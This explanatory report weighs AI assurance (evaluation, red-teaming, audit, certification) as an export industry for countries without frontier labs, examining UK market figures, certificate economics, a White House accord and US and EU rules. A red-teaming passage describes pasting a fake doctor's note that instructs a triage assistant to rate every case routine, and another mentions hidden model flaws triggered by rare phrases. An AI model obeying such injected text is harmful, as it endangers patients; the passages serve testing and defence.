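# AI evaluation and assurance services as an industry for countries without frontier labs

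## What AI assurance services are, and what it means for a country to specialise in them

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating how far people can trust an AI system, and communicating the result to those deciding whether to use it. AI developers do much of this work themselves. Outside firms sell the rest as a service. They test systems, try to make them fail, check developers' claims against evidence, or issue certificates.

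Several governments hope to build an export industry on AI assurance. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, and most other countries have little prospect of matching them. Checking those models, and the many products that other companies make from them, looks like a cheaper way into the AI economy. The UK government argues in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that Britain could lead the world in AI assurance because it is already strong in professional services and technology. In its *Introduction to AI assurance*, it expects the sector to become "an economic activity in its own right" and cites Britain's cyber security industry, worth nearly £4 billion, as an example of a mature sector.

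### One product, five services

Suppose that a company in Dublin sells hospitals a triage assistant. A patient types in symptoms, the assistant rates the case as urgent, same-day or routine, and a nurse sees the rating. The assistant runs on a large language model that the company rents from a US lab. (The company is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. Here an evaluator might write 2,000 patient cases, ask emergency doctors to rate each one, run the same cases through the assistant and count the disagreements. The evaluator might find that the assistant rates 3% of the urgent cases as routine. Such numbers are easier to produce than to interpret. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that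 reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Written cases are tidier than the messages frightened people type on their phones, so the assistant could miss a good deal more of the urgent cases in real use.

Red-teamers try to make the system fail. They describe chest pain in slang, change their story halfway through, or paste in a fake doctor's note that instructs the assistant to rate everything as routine. They deliver a list of failures with steps for reproducing each one. The list doesn't include a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real patients will do these things. If a week of attacks turns up nothing, the assistant may be robust, or the attackers may not have been very good.

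An audit checks claims against evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two main international standards bodies and the usual source of vocabulary for this work, describes an audit as obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements that already exist when the audit begins. The Dublin company promises hospitals that a nurse reviews every "routine" rating within fifteen minutes, and that it reruns its tests whenever the US lab updates the model. Typing into the assistant can't show whether either promise is true, so the auditor has to read logs and staff rosters and talk to the nurses, usually under a confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls confirming a specific claim "verification" and measuring a system's properties "evaluation". The audits it proposes for AI developers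 involve both.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a standard, and a buyer should ask what has been certified. A certifier could certify the triage assistant itself, or it could certify the Dublin company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A hospital can learn from the second certificate that the company has orderly procedures, but not how many heart attacks the assistant misses. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product stops meeting the requirements.

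An accreditation body examines the certifier or testing laboratory, not the triage assistant, and attests that the organisation is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain this is the job of UKAS, the national accreditation service. According to the UK government, as of September 2025 none of the certificates on offer for competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and buyers found it hard to judge what the certificates were worth.

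The general term for testing, inspection, certification and similar activities is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC define as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes it more narrowly, as something that happens before a product enters the market. That description suits products that stay the same after they are sold better than it suits the triage assistant. If the US lab replaces its model in June, the March evaluation describes a product that the hospital no longer uses. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Repeating the evaluation is a nuisance for the hospital, but it means repeat business for assurance firms, provided that customers will pay for the same check several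 times a year.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC also sort these activities by who performs them. If the Dublin company runs the 2,000 cases itself, that is first-party assessment. If a hospital tests the assistant before buying it, that is second-party assessment, because the hospital has an interest as a user. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

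Whether an assessment is first-party depends on who controls it. A consultant who tests the assistant on the company's behalf and under its direction is doing first-party work, even if the consultancy is a separate firm with its own name on the report. On a strict reading, a fair amount of commercial red-teaming probably counts as first-party. ISO/IEC warn against confusing these labels with the parties to a contract, so an assessor paid by the developer can still count as a third party. Whether anyone should believe that assessor is one of the industry's harder problems.

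ISO/IEC list regulators among the organisations that represent users' interests, which makes their checks second-party. A state institute that tests models to protect the public therefore looks more like a second party than a third. But Brundage and colleagues cite two public bodies that test advanced models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as examples of third-party assessment, and most writers on AI policy do the same. In this looser and more common sense, a third party is anyone other than the developer or the customer.

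### Two products under one name

Talk of "the AI assurance industry" usually runs together two products with different buyers.

Frontier assurance is the assessment of the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best across a broad set of tests. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the system; theft of models or data; and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Much of this work requires the developer's cooperation, and people who can do it well could often get a job at a frontier lab. Above all, there are few clients: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, depending on the definition, perhaps a dozen more, some of them Chinese.

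Application assurance means assessing the products that companies build on such models, in the setting where people will use them. The possible clients are every hospital, bank, recruiter and ministry that buys AI, and every company that sells it to them, so there are at least thousands of them. Their questions are narrow and local. An Irish hospital might ask whether a triage assistant copes with an eighty-year-old who plays down her pain, and whether tired nurses still overrule it. Answering well depends much more on knowing emergency medicine and Irish hospitals than on knowing how to train a model.

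Institutions already treat the two separately. Brundage and colleagues' proposal excludes companies that only deploy other people's models. The UK government makes a similar division. AISI works on the security risks of advanced AI, while the government's plans for an assurance market cover the whole chain of companies that build, adapt and use AI systems.

The commercial risks differ too. A frontier assessor with five possible clients loses a fifth of its market if it falls out with one of them. Losing a single hospital matters little to an application assessor, but it has to learn a new product for every job and will struggle to charge as much as a frontier assessor. An estimate that counts thousands of application customers therefore does little to support a strategy of testing frontier models, and alarm about frontier models is poor evidence that hospitals will buy audits.

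Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This seems right for some claims and too strong for others. The Dublin company cannot promise that the US lab protects patients' data properly, or that the model has no hidden flaw that a rare phrase would trigger, unless someone with access to the lab has checked. But the 3% miss rate on 2,000 cases measures the assistant's behaviour, and a hospital can use it without knowing how the lab trained the model, as long as the model stays the same.

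### Which countries lack a frontier lab

A country is without a frontier lab if no domestically controlled company there builds frontier models. Having a frontier lab therefore requires both domestic control and frontier capability. Most of the interesting countries meet only one of these conditions, but Singapore is easy to classify because it meets neither.

Google DeepMind, one of the leading labs, developed in London, but Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, so Britain counts as a country without a frontier lab. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, treats Britain's failure to keep the company British-owned as a major strategic loss. Britain probably still gains from hosting DeepMind, since researchers who leave can join or found evaluation firms nearby, but a US parent company decides who may test the models.

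The French company Mistral released a trillion-parameter open model called Large 4 in October 2026. Mistral considers it the best open model built in the West (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks it as the best model from outside the US and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026). The French trade publication LeMagIT concludes that Large 4 cannot compete with the models of Anthropic and OpenAI (*Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois*, 2026).

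France is the hardest of the three to classify. If "frontier" means the best models of the day, France has no frontier lab. If it means no more than a year behind them, as in Brundage and colleagues' definition, Mistral might qualify. The answer could also change, since Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reports that the company has raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

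Canada has been paying for control over an AI developer. In October 2026, the federal government took a stake in the Toronto developer Cohere, which promised to stay Canadian (Potter, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, 2026). A month earlier, Cohere had signed a merger agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). Cohere plans headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto, so it may become hard to say which country's national champion it is. If Mistral's model is the most capable from outside the US and China, Cohere's models rank below it, and Canada has no frontier lab either.

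Ottawa's stake in Cohere creates a complication for any Canadian assurance industry, because Cohere's competitors may doubt the impartiality of a publicly funded Canadian laboratory that offers to test their models.

### What specialising means in trade

A country has a comparative advantage in a service if it gives up less of everything else to produce that service than other countries do, even if it isn't the best at producing it. American engineers might be better than British ones at both building and auditing models, but the US could still gain by concentrating on building models and buying its audits from Britain.

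Nobody can observe comparative advantage directly, so economists infer it from what countries actually sell. The usual measure is revealed comparative advantage, or RCA, which Béla Balassa proposed in 1965:

RCA = (country's assurance exports / its total exports) ÷ (world assurance exports / world total exports)

An RCA above 1 means that assurance makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of the world's. In an invented example, the world exports $30,000 billion of goods and services, of which $6 billion, or 0.02%, is AI assurance. A small country exports $300 billion in total, including $0.3 billion of assurance. That is a share of 0.1%, so its RCA is 5 and it has specialised in assurance. A large country exports $6,000 billion in total, including $1.2 billion of assurance. It sells four times as much assurance as the small country, but its share is 0.02%, so its RCA is only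 1 and it has not specialised.

A high RCA can easily be misleading. A country with total exports of $5 billion would also score 5 from a single $5 million contract. RCA also doesn't account for who owns the exporting firms, so a country can score well while the profits go abroad. For now, RCA is useful as a concept but can't be calculated from official trade figures, which have no separate line for AI assurance. The UK government says that Britain's AI assurance market is larger, relative to economic activity, than those of the US, Germany and France. This doesn't show that Britain has a high RCA, because British firms could be selling almost entirely to each other.

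A country can also specialise to gain leverage over others. Chatham House lists specialisation as one of four routes for middle powers, alongside aligning with a superpower, pooling resources with other states, and hedging between suppliers. Its examples are ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, which is Dutch, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Assurance is not among the niches it suggests, which are hardware components, chip fabrication, energy for data centres and AI applications in particular fields. Assurance would also give a country less leverage than ASML's machines do. A chipmaker that loses access to those machines has no other supplier, but a developer that dislikes one auditor can usually find another. A country might therefore earn a good income from assurance without gaining any leverage.

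### The argument in seven premises

The case for specialising in AI assurance rests on seven premises.

1. Buyers will pay. Either laws and contracts oblige developers and their customers to buy outside assurance, or they want it enough to buy it anyway.
2. Firms can cover their costs, including the salaries of people whom frontier labs would also like to hire.
3. Paid reports can be credible, even when the company under review is the one paying.
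4. Evaluators abroad can get access to the models they need to test, and keep it when a developer or its government would prefer otherwise.
5. State institutes help private firms rather than displace them. A public body that tests models free of charge may train a country's future evaluators, or it may take the work they would have lived on.
6. Customers and regulators in other countries accept the results. Without that, the Dublin company must pay for a fresh assessment in every market it enters.
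7. The income stays at home and the niche beats the alternatives. Foreign buyers may take over the best firms, as Google did with DeepMind, and the same money and engineers could go into something else.

The remaining sections test these premises. All seven, or nearly all, must hold for the argument to justify a national strategy. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven held would be about 21%. They are not independent, however. A law that obliges hospitals to buy certificates will normally also specify whose certificates count, so premises 1 and 6 may well both hold or both fail. How much each premise matters also depends on the product. Access is the main weak point for a firm that wants to test frontier models, while a firm that tests triage assistants faces a greater risk that a foreign health ministry will not recognise its certificates.

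## How large the market is, and what the figures count

Nearly all British claims about the size of the AI assurance industry go back to one estimate, given in the UK government's 2025 roadmap. That estimate is over 524 companies, about 12,500 jobs and about £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA) in 2024. The government thinks GVA could reach over £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption.

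GVA is the value of a firm's output minus the inputs it buys. If an evaluator charges the Dublin company £100,000 to test its triage assistant and spends £40,000 on computing and freelance doctors, its GVA is £60,000. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, British AI firms had £23.9 billion of revenue and £11.8 billion of GVA. If assurance firms have a similar ratio of GVA to revenue, £1.01 billion of GVA corresponds to about £2 billion of revenue.

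### Who the 524 companies are

The estimate first appeared in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis, which *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) dates to May 2024. The "2024" figures therefore can't cover the whole year, though people still quote them in late 2026.

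These firms are hard to count because statisticians normally sort companies by industry code and AI doesn't have one, as the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* explains. Researchers have to infer what each company does from its website, news coverage and official filings. For *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, an earlier project on a neighbouring market, Frontier Economics used a web crawl of more than 2 million businesses' descriptions of their own services. It probably found the AI assurance firms in a similar way. But companies describe themselves to attract customers, and a consultancy can easily add a page about responsible AI to its website. The Office for National Statistics may produce better numbers, and its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out its plans.

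DSIT divides the 524 firms into four groups:

- 84 specialised firms, which sell AI assurance as a core product
- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, such as consultancies that sell AI assurance alongside other things
- 33 in-house adopters, which use AI and check it themselves

The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the GVA, which leaves £0.65 billion for the other 440 firms. DSIT doesn't split that remainder, but in its employment figures, specialists and AI developers together have 96% of the jobs. That leaves about 500 jobs for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, or two or three each. If these firms' share of GVA is as small as their share of jobs, they add little to the total, and AI developers account for roughly £0.6 billion, more than half of what DSIT counts as the market.

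Some of those developers sell testing tools to other companies, but much of their work is presumably first-party assessment of their own products, which nobody buys separately and no country can export except as part of the product. If the Dublin company were British and hired three engineers to test its assistant, the assurance market would grow by this way of counting, although no assurance firm had gained a customer. If the company then replaced the engineers with an outside firm at the same cost, the measured market would hardly change.

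DSIT's count also excludes non-profits, universities and research organisations, because they don't provide commercial services, and government agencies, because they aren't firms. Karner and colleagues, who interviewed officials and suppliers, found that Britain's national security organisations built their own assurance teams when the outside market was new, and still do most of their assurance work themselves. The £1.01 billion is therefore an awkward measure of an industry that sells independent checks, because it includes a bank checking its own software but excludes a non-profit checking somebody else's.

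### 524 firms or 161

In the same roadmap, the UK government also attributes the figure of "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" to the November 2024 study. The study's main report doesn't contain this figure, and no combination of the four groups adds up to 161.

The most likely explanation is that the 161 are third-party firms based in Britain, made up of the 84 specialists, which DSIT calls UK-based, and 77 of the 182 diversified firms. The 524 would then also include developers, in-house adopters and the British offices of foreign consultancies. This is a guess, but it fits the government's remark that third-party firms make up "a relatively small portion" of the market.

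The industry is much smaller under a narrower definition. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, produced by the consultancy Perspective Economics, counted only firms that secure AI systems. It found 66 in Britain, including 14 specialists.

For a national strategy, the specialists' £0.36 billion is probably a better starting point than £1.01 billion, though it still includes a good deal of advice, training and compliance software as well as testing. The average is about £4.3 million per firm, but DSIT describes most of the 84 firms as small or very small, so a few larger ones must raise the average. Their main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, so these firms mostly work in application assurance.

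AI assurance generates less GVA per job than the AI sector as a whole. Its £1.01 billion of GVA and 12,500 jobs work out to about £81,000 per job, compared with about £137,000 across the sector, which had 86,139 jobs in 2024. GVA has to cover wages, employers' taxes and profits, so £81,000 is enough for a decent professional salary but not for the pay of someone a frontier lab wants to hire.

### From £1 billion to £18.8 billion

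The annual growth rate behind a forecast is easy to work out:

annual growth = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

In 2024, DSIT forecast that the UK's AI assurance market would grow from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion by 2035. That is growth of about 18.5% a year, which doubles the market roughly every four years. Frontier Economics explains in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the forecast extends the growth of the previous five years and assumes that many of the market's current barriers persist. Extending a trend is crude, and young markets often grow quickly because they start from almost nothing, but readers can see where the number comes from.

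Ten months later the government published the £18.8 billion forecast. It has the same starting value and end date as the earlier forecast, but annual growth is now about 30%. The result is nearly three times as large because the government now assumes that Britain will address the barriers to AI adoption. The roadmap doesn't explain how the government calculated the new figure, so readers can't check how much adoption it assumes or how much assurance it expects each new user to buy. The government is also inconsistent about whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum. The roadmap gives it as "over" £18.8 billion, while a ministerial statement to UK Parliament gives it as "as much as" £18.8 billion.

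The £18.8 billion forecast for 2035 is more than the GVA of the entire British AI sector in 2024, when assurance was about 9% as large as that sector. If that ratio held, the AI sector would have to reach roughly £220 billion by 2035 for assurance to reach £18.8 billion. Growth on that scale is possible, given how fast AI is improving. DSIT cites a prediction that the British AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, in which case £18.8 billion would be 2.5% of it. But $1 trillion is more than a quarter of Britain's current GDP, so that prediction is weak support for the assurance forecast.

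The UK government used to say that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. When an MP asked for the evidence, the minister said the number came from a 2023 report commissioned by Google (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's own newer estimate is £55–140 billion in 2030, with £120 billion as the central figure for adoption, and the minister called these estimates "hugely uncertain". A forecast for assurance that depends on adoption must be at least as uncertain.

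Two DSIT figures give better reasons to expect growth. DSIT estimates that possible demand exceeds current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, though that range is wide and "possible" demand includes customers who have so far chosen not to buy. DSIT also counted 84 specialised firms, while a government study about two years earlier, in 2023, had found 17. Some of that increase probably comes from a more thorough search.

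On this evidence, £6.53 billion is a reasonable projection if recent growth continues. The £18.8 billion is closer to an aspiration.

### The $276 billion world market

The largest figure in circulation is a world market of $276 billion by 2030. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made it widely known. The figure comes from a model by Juniper Ventures, which puts the market at $1.6 billion in 2023. To reach $276 billion in seven years, the market would have to grow by 109% a year. Juniper Ventures is a San Francisco investment firm that backs only AI assurance companies, according to DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. An investor can build a good model of the market it invests in, but an independent estimate would be useful.

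The projection covers much more than evaluation and audit. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list five kinds of "AI assurance technology":

- techniques for aligning AI systems with their developers' goals
- security for AI systems and infrastructure, including tamper-proof enclosures for chips
- tools for auditing AI, along with auditing services
- tools for managing risk, such as monitoring and incident-response software
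- digital authentication, such as watermarks for AI-generated content and IDs for AI agents

Most of the services that a small country might hope to sell fall under the third heading. Making watermarks or chip enclosures is a different business from testing triage assistants, and it requires different people. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways acknowledge that the category is broad and say that it includes technologies that don't exist yet.

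The British and global estimates also measure different things. Britain's £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion, or four-fifths of Juniper Ventures' estimate of the world market a year earlier, even though Juniper's definition is broader. Britain plainly didn't have four-fifths of the world market, so dividing one estimate by the other doesn't give its market share.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways make a more careful estimate by assuming that Britain wins the same share of AI assurance as it had of cyber security in 2022, about 8.5%. British companies would then earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) in revenue in 2030. The similarity to the government's £18.8 billion appears to be a coincidence rather than independent support, because their figure is revenue in 2030 from all five technologies, while the government's is gross value added (GVA) in 2035 from a narrower set of activities.

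These figures are easy to mix up. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the roadmap forecasts nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the roadmap's date is 2035. Reaching £18.8 billion by 2030 would take growth of about 63% a year instead of 30%. The paper also credits the 12,500 jobs to an ecosystem that grew up around AISI and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. AISI was only about six months old when Frontier Economics finished its analysis, so most of those jobs must have come from somewhere else.

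Forecasts for AI security alone are far smaller. Gartner (2026) expects the world market for securing AI to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% on 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. If it kept growing at the 2027–28 rate, it would reach about $20 billion in 2030, or 7% of Juniper's $276 billion. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expects nearly $8 billion by 2030, and that companies' total spending on AI could reach $400 billion by then. For Juniper's projection to be right too, the world would have to spend more than two-thirds as much on assurance as companies spend on AI. The definitions don't match exactly, since Juniper includes hardware security, for example, but it's hard to see how its other four categories could supply the missing $250 billion or so.

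### Britain against other countries, and exports

The government's claim that Britain is ahead of the US, Germany and France for its size comes from DSIT's study. techUK, Britain's technology trade body, repeats it in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, and Frontier Economics makes a similar claim. None of them gives the other countries' figures with the claim.

The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain's assurance industry is larger relative to its economy if American assurance contributes less than roughly £8 billion. The thresholds for Germany and France are about £1.3 billion and £0.9 billion. Britain may well come out ahead. But the British total includes AI developers' work, so a fair comparison would have to include the testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta do in the US, which must come to a great deal of money.

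Terminology could also bias the comparison. "AI assurance" is largely a British term, and DSIT notes that American institutions tend to say "AI risk management". If the researchers searched company websites for the British term, they would have missed American firms that do the same work under another name, and German and French firms that describe it in their own languages. Until somebody publishes the foreign figures and explains how they were collected, the claim remains plausible but unproven.

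Neither DSIT nor the roadmap estimates Britain's exports of AI assurance, the figure that matters most for an export strategy, and there seems to be no measured figure for any other country either. If the British specialists' sales are twice their GVA, as in the AI sector generally, they sell about £0.7 billion a year. Even if they sold all of it abroad, it would make up less than 0.1% of Britain's exports of goods and services, which total roughly £900 billion. The real share is probably well below that, because their customers include many British banks and drug companies.

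## Who pays for assurance, and why

An assurance industry needs customers who will pay year after year, and usually the customer is the company whose product is under test. This looks odd, but there is a simple reason for it. Suppose that a thorough test of the Dublin company's triage assistant costs €200,000. A hospital that pays €100,000 a year for the assistant won't spend twice as much on checking it, whereas the company can spread the cost over all its hospitals. The company will buy the test if

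extra sales + savings on liability and insurance > assessor's fee + cost of preparing

The extra sales depend on what hospitals make of the certificate, and this is where demand can fall apart.

### When customers can't tell certificates apart

Suppose half the triage assistants on the market are good and half are bad. A hospital would pay €100,000 a year for one it knew to be good and €40,000 for one it knew to be bad. If it can't tell which it is buying, it pays the average, €70,000. The Dublin company sells a good assistant to twenty hospitals.

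Two certificates are on sale. The strict one costs €200,000 a year, and only good assistants pass. The lax one costs €20,000, and everything passes. The table gives the company's yearly sales minus the cost of the certificate. (All these figures are invented.)

| Hospitals' behaviour | Strict certificate | Lax certificate | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can tell the certificates apart | €1.80m | €0.78m | €0.80m |
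| They can't, but they distrust uncertified products | €1.20m | €1.38m | €0.80m |
| They can't, and they ignore certificates | €1.20m | €1.38m | €1.40m |

If hospitals can tell the certificates apart, they assume any assistant without the strict certificate is bad, and the company gains €1 million a year by buying it. If they can't, every seller buys the lax certificate, so a certified assistant is only average and sells for €70,000. The company would then lose €180,000 by choosing the strict certificate. Hospitals may eventually notice that certified assistants are no better than the rest and stop asking for certificates. Even the lax certificate would then be a waste of €20,000, and the market for certificates would disappear. This is a version of the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough to keep good cars on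 the market.

A company can recover the cost of a strict certificate even if only some hospitals can tell it from a lax one. If all sellers start with lax certificates, the Dublin company earns an extra €30,000 from each hospital that recognises the strict one, so it needs six such hospitals out of twenty to recover the additional €180,000. Once good sellers normally hold the strict certificate, those hospitals take a lax one as a sign of a bad product. The strict certificate then earns the company €60,000 more per hospital than a lax one would, so it needs only three such hospitals. A market for strict certificates is therefore harder to start than to keep going, which is a reasonable argument for temporary public support.

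Britain looks closer to the second row than the first, since the government found that buyers struggle to judge what assurance certificates are worth. Experts may struggle too. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI systems or how they might arise. Without such agreement, it can be hard to tell which of two assessments is stricter.

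Legally requiring sellers to hold a certificate prevents the collapse in the third row. But if the law accepts any certificate, sellers buy the cheapest one, as in the second row. Good assessors need both buyers with a reason to pay and someone who can recognise good work.

### The White House accord

The most prominent new source of demand is a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies undertook to set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

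- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the accord, the outside assessor's job is to establish whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)). This is an audit of the company's controls and needn't include new measurements of what the model can do, so a company could comply by hiring accountants and security auditors rather than specialists in testing models.

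The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

It also came without dates, but the administration and the companies agreed on some on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. (SpaceX,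 which owns xAI, now appears on the list in its place.) The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Under these deadlines, the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The auditors could spend January helping to write the standards, but they would later be checking their own work.

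The accord is also vague about who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain if the companies had to use accredited assessors. But she is right about the gap, which is the problem in the second row of the table. The board committees might partly make up for it, since their members will see the reports and can ask what an auditor left out. Customers may not see the reports, because publication isn't one of the four layers.

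The developer chooses the assessor, which raises the separate problem of whether to trust an auditor hired this way. The four layers don't exclude foreign firms, but the companies had four weeks to meet the date they agreed, which favours assessors they already know. The accord matters more as a possible draft of a future law than as a source of income. If each of the six companies paid $10 million a year, an invented figure, the total would be $60 million, or about £45 million. Britain's specialised assurance firms probably already sell £0.7 billion a year, so this would be around 6% of their sales.

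### American state laws

Illinois has gone further than the White House. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, and it regulates auditors' access and how the results are retained and published, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. This duty is binding and gives auditors annual income. But it falls on much the same companies as the accord does, and a developer will presumably try to satisfy both with one audit, so total demand is likely to be less than the sum of the two.

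California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and neither requires anyone to buy an audit. One of them, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy, a legislative tracker, reproduces the full text in *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish what applicants have to submit, the criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending IVOs that fall short. It must at least consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law explicitly says that companies don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California.

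AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which the same agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit. Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, sign and date their reports, and decline work where an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the legislature softened these rules. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way.

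SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. If a hospital paid for a test of how many heart attacks an AI tool misses, the test would probably not qualify. California has regulated the auditors before creating much demand for covered audits, which will depend on how many other state laws impose duties that a company might want an auditor to check.

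An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to pay for assurance. If somebody sued a developer over an injury or property damage, and a state-approved body had certified the AI at the time, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators removed this provision (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In the final law, a completed audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The original version would have made a certificate valuable to any developer worried about lawsuits, even if its customers didn't know about the certificate. It would also have protected developers certified by lax bodies, unless the state had been good at weeding those bodies out.

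Foreign firms can apply to be auditors under SB 813, which covers individuals, partnerships, universities, non-profits and corporations and doesn't require them to be American. Where practicable, the agency must also accept audits that companies obtained to meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere. A British firm could perhaps audit a developer once for both Europe and California, though an American competitor could do the same. AB 1405 gives accounting firms with Californian permits a small advantage over other auditors, such as a specialist laboratory in Singapore. The permit holders are exempt from some of its reporting and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

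Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. The coalition also thinks Virginia could be a good place for IVO start-ups because so many technology companies near Washington already work for the government. Countries without frontier labs may therefore have to compete with Virginia to host this industry.

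More AI audit laws seem likely, but California's timetable suggests the first audits under its system will happen in 2028 or 2029. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, gave an earlier date, telling MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She also said California's laws were groundwork for later duties to commission audits.

Even a law requiring audits may not produce many sales. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have had an audit without posting it where applicants could find it. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law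 covers their software, and a company that decides it doesn't has no reason to pay an auditor. Frontier developers will find it harder to avoid the Illinois law this way, because regulators know who they are.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more companies than any American audit law, but it lets most of them assess themselves.

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in one of two ways. One is through a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. In seven of these areas, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements, draws up the documents and declares that it conforms, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications or scoring borrowers doesn't need an outside assessor.

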